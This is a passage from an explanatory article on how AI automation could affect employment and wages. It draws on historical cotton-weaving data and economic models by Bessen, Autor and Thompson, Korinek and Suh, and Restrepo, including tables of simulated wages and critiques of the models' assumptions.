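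In the five-task example, the most a firm would pay the worker for the last task is the difference between output with and without that worker. Ignoring the cost of the machines, this is 5*q*⁴ − *q*⁵. It is 4 when *q* is 1, rises to 256 when *q* is 4, and then falls to zero when *q* reaches 5. Better machines can make a worker more valuable for a long time and then quickly make that worker unnecessary. A commenter on Imas's essay similarly warned white-collar workers not to become complacent.

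The model probably overstates how much extra time improves quality. A lawyer who spends five times as long on a strategy is unlikely to produce one that is five times as good. If quality rises with the square root of time, the machine only needs to be 2.2 times as good as the worker originally was to take over the last task. The O-ring model also describes an individual worker better than a whole economy, where firms can reorganise and customers can buy something else, as the hosts of the podcast Empiricrafting point out.

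Some evidence suggests that workers do shift their effort. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that firms' demand for an occupation falls as AI can do more of its tasks on average. The loss is smaller when AI's abilities are concentrated in a few of those tasks, because workers can spend more time on the others. This result fits Gans and Goldfarb's model, although it doesn't show that the quality of the remaining work improved.

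### Weavers and the demand for cloth

American cotton mills show how employment can grow even when machines remove nearly all the labour from each unit of a product. According to Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, output per hour of labour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, so a yard of cloth came to need about 97% less labour. But Americans consumed a hundred times as much cotton cloth by the end of the century, so on these figures making it took about three times as much labour.

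In a competitive market, a 1% rise in productivity lowers the price by about 1% and changes employment by about ε − 1 percent, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Bessen estimates that ε for cotton cloth was 2.13 in 1810, so each 1% gain in productivity raised employment by about 1.1%. By 1995 ε was 0.02, and the same gain cut employment by almost 1%.

Bessen's explanation is that people value different uses of cloth differently. When cloth was expensive, many people could afford only the clothes they needed most. As it became cheaper, they bought more clothes and then things like curtains. Eventually they had nearly all the cloth they wanted, so lower prices hardly increased sales. American makers of woven cotton and synthetic fabrics employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although imports caused some of that decline.

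Where there is a large unmet demand for work, such as care for elderly people, partial automation could create jobs for decades, and faster automation would create them sooner. The job growth stops when customers have enough or when machines take over the last task, since meeting demand then no longer requires workers.

More jobs don't guarantee good pay, and the new jobs may go to different people. According to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), when Britain adopted power looms, several hundred thousand skilled hand weavers were replaced by a smaller number of machine operators, who earned less and worked in dangerous conditions. MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) describes how weavers' wages collapsed and stayed low for decades while profits and output boomed.

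The work that remained at the power looms took skill. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, found that much of the labour saved in nineteenth-century cotton weaving came from what weavers learned, not from inventions. But hand-weaving skills were of little use at a power loom, and the people who learned the new skills were often not the hand weavers who had lost their work.

### Expert tasks and simple tasks

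Pay for the remaining work also depends on how many people can do it. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, assume that experts can do simple tasks but beginners can't do expert ones, and that each worker must be able to do every task in the job that machines don't do. If software automates the simple tasks, only experts can do what is left, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it automates the expert tasks, more people qualify and pay falls.

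Computers took over many routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks after 1980, but with opposite results. Wages in the table are hourly and adjusted for inflation.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks left | Solving problems, making decisions | Counting, stocking, weighing |
| Workers in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Workers in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
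| Wage in 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Wage in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They didn't judge the expertise of each task themselves, but measured it by how rare and specialised the words in the task's official description were. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared. Occupations that lost expert tasks tended to have falling relative wages and rising employment, while those that lost simple tasks tended to have the reverse.

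Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen for another reason. If firms needed only so much accounting, higher productivity would have reduced the number of clerks, as it did with textile workers. That alone would not explain why the clerks' pay rose.

Taxi driving is a more recent example. Thompson told MIT Sloan that drivers used to need detailed knowledge of local streets, until satellite navigation took over that part of the job. The result was lower wages and many more drivers.

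A task can be hard for machines without requiring human expertise. No language model in Artificial Analysis' robot test managed to put laundry in a washing machine, but almost any adult can do it. If most of the last few percent of tasks are like this, millions of people will be able to compete for them. Rewiring an old house is also hard for a robot, but it takes training and often a licence, so electricians could keep a high wage for longer.

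Firms can also change which skills a job needs. Gans describes a radiologist who reads images and advises other doctors. If AI reads the images, the hospital could have the radiologist both check the AI and advise doctors, or hire a specialist to do the checking. The radiologist's pay could come to depend mainly on skills that hardly affected it before.

### When labour stops being scarce

Korinek and Suh model pay across a whole economy. In their basic model, all workers have the same skills, so anyone who loses a task can move to any remaining task. Automating a task affects wages in two ways. Output rises because plentiful machines replace scarce workers, and this pushes wages up. But the displaced workers crowd into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down. The first effect is stronger at low levels of automation and the second at high levels.

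In one of their examples, machines can do ten times as much work as people, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.2. The table shows output and wages calculated from their formula, both set to 1 when nothing is automated.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1 |

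The wage falls by 85% as the share of tasks automated goes from 82% to 91%, even though output keeps rising and machines still can't do the last 9% of tasks.

As with reserved jobs, labour stays scarce only while people's share of tasks is larger than their share of all the work that people and machines can do. In this example people can do 1/11 of all the work, so the threshold is 91% automation. At 82%, each human task gets about 5.6 units of work and each automated task gets 12.2, so an extra worker is more valuable than an extra machine. At 91%, every task gets 11 units, and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. A low σ makes wages higher before the threshold and their fall steeper, but does not move the threshold.

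Adding machines raises the threshold, so wages depend on whether investment in machines keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate this with different spreads of task difficulty. In their business-as-usual scenario, where people's share of tasks shrinks by 1% a year, wages and output both grow by about 2% a year. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three, when machines still can't do roughly 16% of tasks.

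The fourth scenario combines a burst of automation with a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse at first because machines take over many tasks faster than the economy can build up capital. By about year nine, there is enough capital to make labour scarce again, and wages start to grow. A hard last few percent of tasks can therefore let wages grow again, but only after years in which workers earn no more than it would cost to use machines in their place.

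*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes a similar race that determines total labour income. As the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero, total labour income collapses only if the share shrinks faster than better tools and a more productive economy raise the value of the remaining work. For example, if the share halves while the value of work in each remaining task triples, total pay rises by half.

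Korinek and Suh's results change considerably when they add other features of a real economy. If a fixed resource such as minerals receives 10% of income, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though some tasks always need people. This happens because the economy runs into diminishing returns and stops building up capital, while automation continues. But if AI also speeds up research, new technology can make both people and machines more productive, and wages can grow again after a collapse.

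In another version of the model, workers differ in skill. Those whose hardest task can be done by machines earn only what the machine work would cost, while a shrinking group who can do harder tasks earn more and more. The average wage could then rise while most people's pay fell.

### What it would cost to replace a worker

Restrepo (2025, *We Won't be Missed*) studies an economy in which AI can do any work given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. Restrepo, a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, which might include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. The economy can grow indefinitely without more supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and customer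 support.

In this model, bottleneck work has to keep expanding while the number of people is fixed, so AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. People may still do some of it alongside AI. People may also keep doing some supplementary work without AI, even though AI could do it, because the computing power would produce more if used elsewhere.

Suppose the computing power needed to do an hour of a potter's work could instead produce $40 worth of other goods. If the potter earns $25 an hour, nobody has a reason to automate the work. If potters' pay rose above $40 an hour, automation would become worthwhile. People can therefore keep doing a task forever even if it never pays well.

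A worker who competes directly with AI earns exactly what replacing them would cost:

wage = *A* × *c*,

where *A* is the output from one unit of computing power and *c* is the number of units it takes to do the worker's job. In Restrepo's model both settle at fixed values in the long run. Wages therefore stop growing, while output keeps growing with the supply of computing power. If all work is bottleneck work and replacing every worker would take as much computing power as the economy already has, labour receives half of all income. After ten doublings of computing power, it receives about 0.1%.

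Restrepo also shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before computers automated any work. If they earned less, some of them could leave, set up a zone without AI and produce what people used to produce. Korinek and Suh's example is consistent with this, since the wage ends at 1, where it began, though that is 85% below its peak.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) respond in *Discussion* that today's economy is already partly automated, so a comparison with no automation does little to show whether today's workers would gain from further automation. They cite Autor and Thompson's finding that wages tend to fall when automation removes workers' most expert tasks. This is a strong objection, because Restrepo's result could still hold even if today's workers lost a large part of their pay.

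They also question the assumption that doubling labour and computing power doubles output. If growth also needs minerals or other scarce materials, each additional unit of computing power may produce less. That would lower the cost of replacing a worker, measured in goods, and with it the worker's pay. Restrepo anticipates this objection, arguing that AI could help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the total of wages and income from scarce resources would still rise, but a rise in that total helps workers only if they own some of those resources.

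Other criticisms make human work look more secure. Restrepo's model excludes work that needs a person by definition, such as sport, and computing power may grow more slowly than Restrepo assumes. Thompson and colleagues note that the performance of general-purpose processors improved by 52% a year around the turn of the century but by only 4% a year in 2015–2018, although the graphics chips used for AI kept improving for longer. If computing stayed expensive, people could remain cheaper than AI long after it could do their jobs.

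How workers' pay reaches its final level depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages change smoothly. If further automation requires better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay. People whose skills are still essential can earn a large premium until AI learns the last task that needs those skills. Their pay then drops to the cost of the computing power that replaces them.

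Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports a similar pattern in American construction. Workers on data centres earn about $81,800 a year on average, 32% more than workers on other building sites. This is weak evidence for Restrepo's theory, because robots can't yet do most of the work on either kind of site. The difference more likely reflects the rush to build data centres, so it could disappear when the rush ends, even if the work is never automated.

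Restrepo suggests that governments could use a universal income to redistribute the income that no longer goes to workers, or treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and pay everyone part of the return. Thompson and colleagues doubt that the politics would be simple, because wealth could give the owners of AI companies the power to decide how income is shared.
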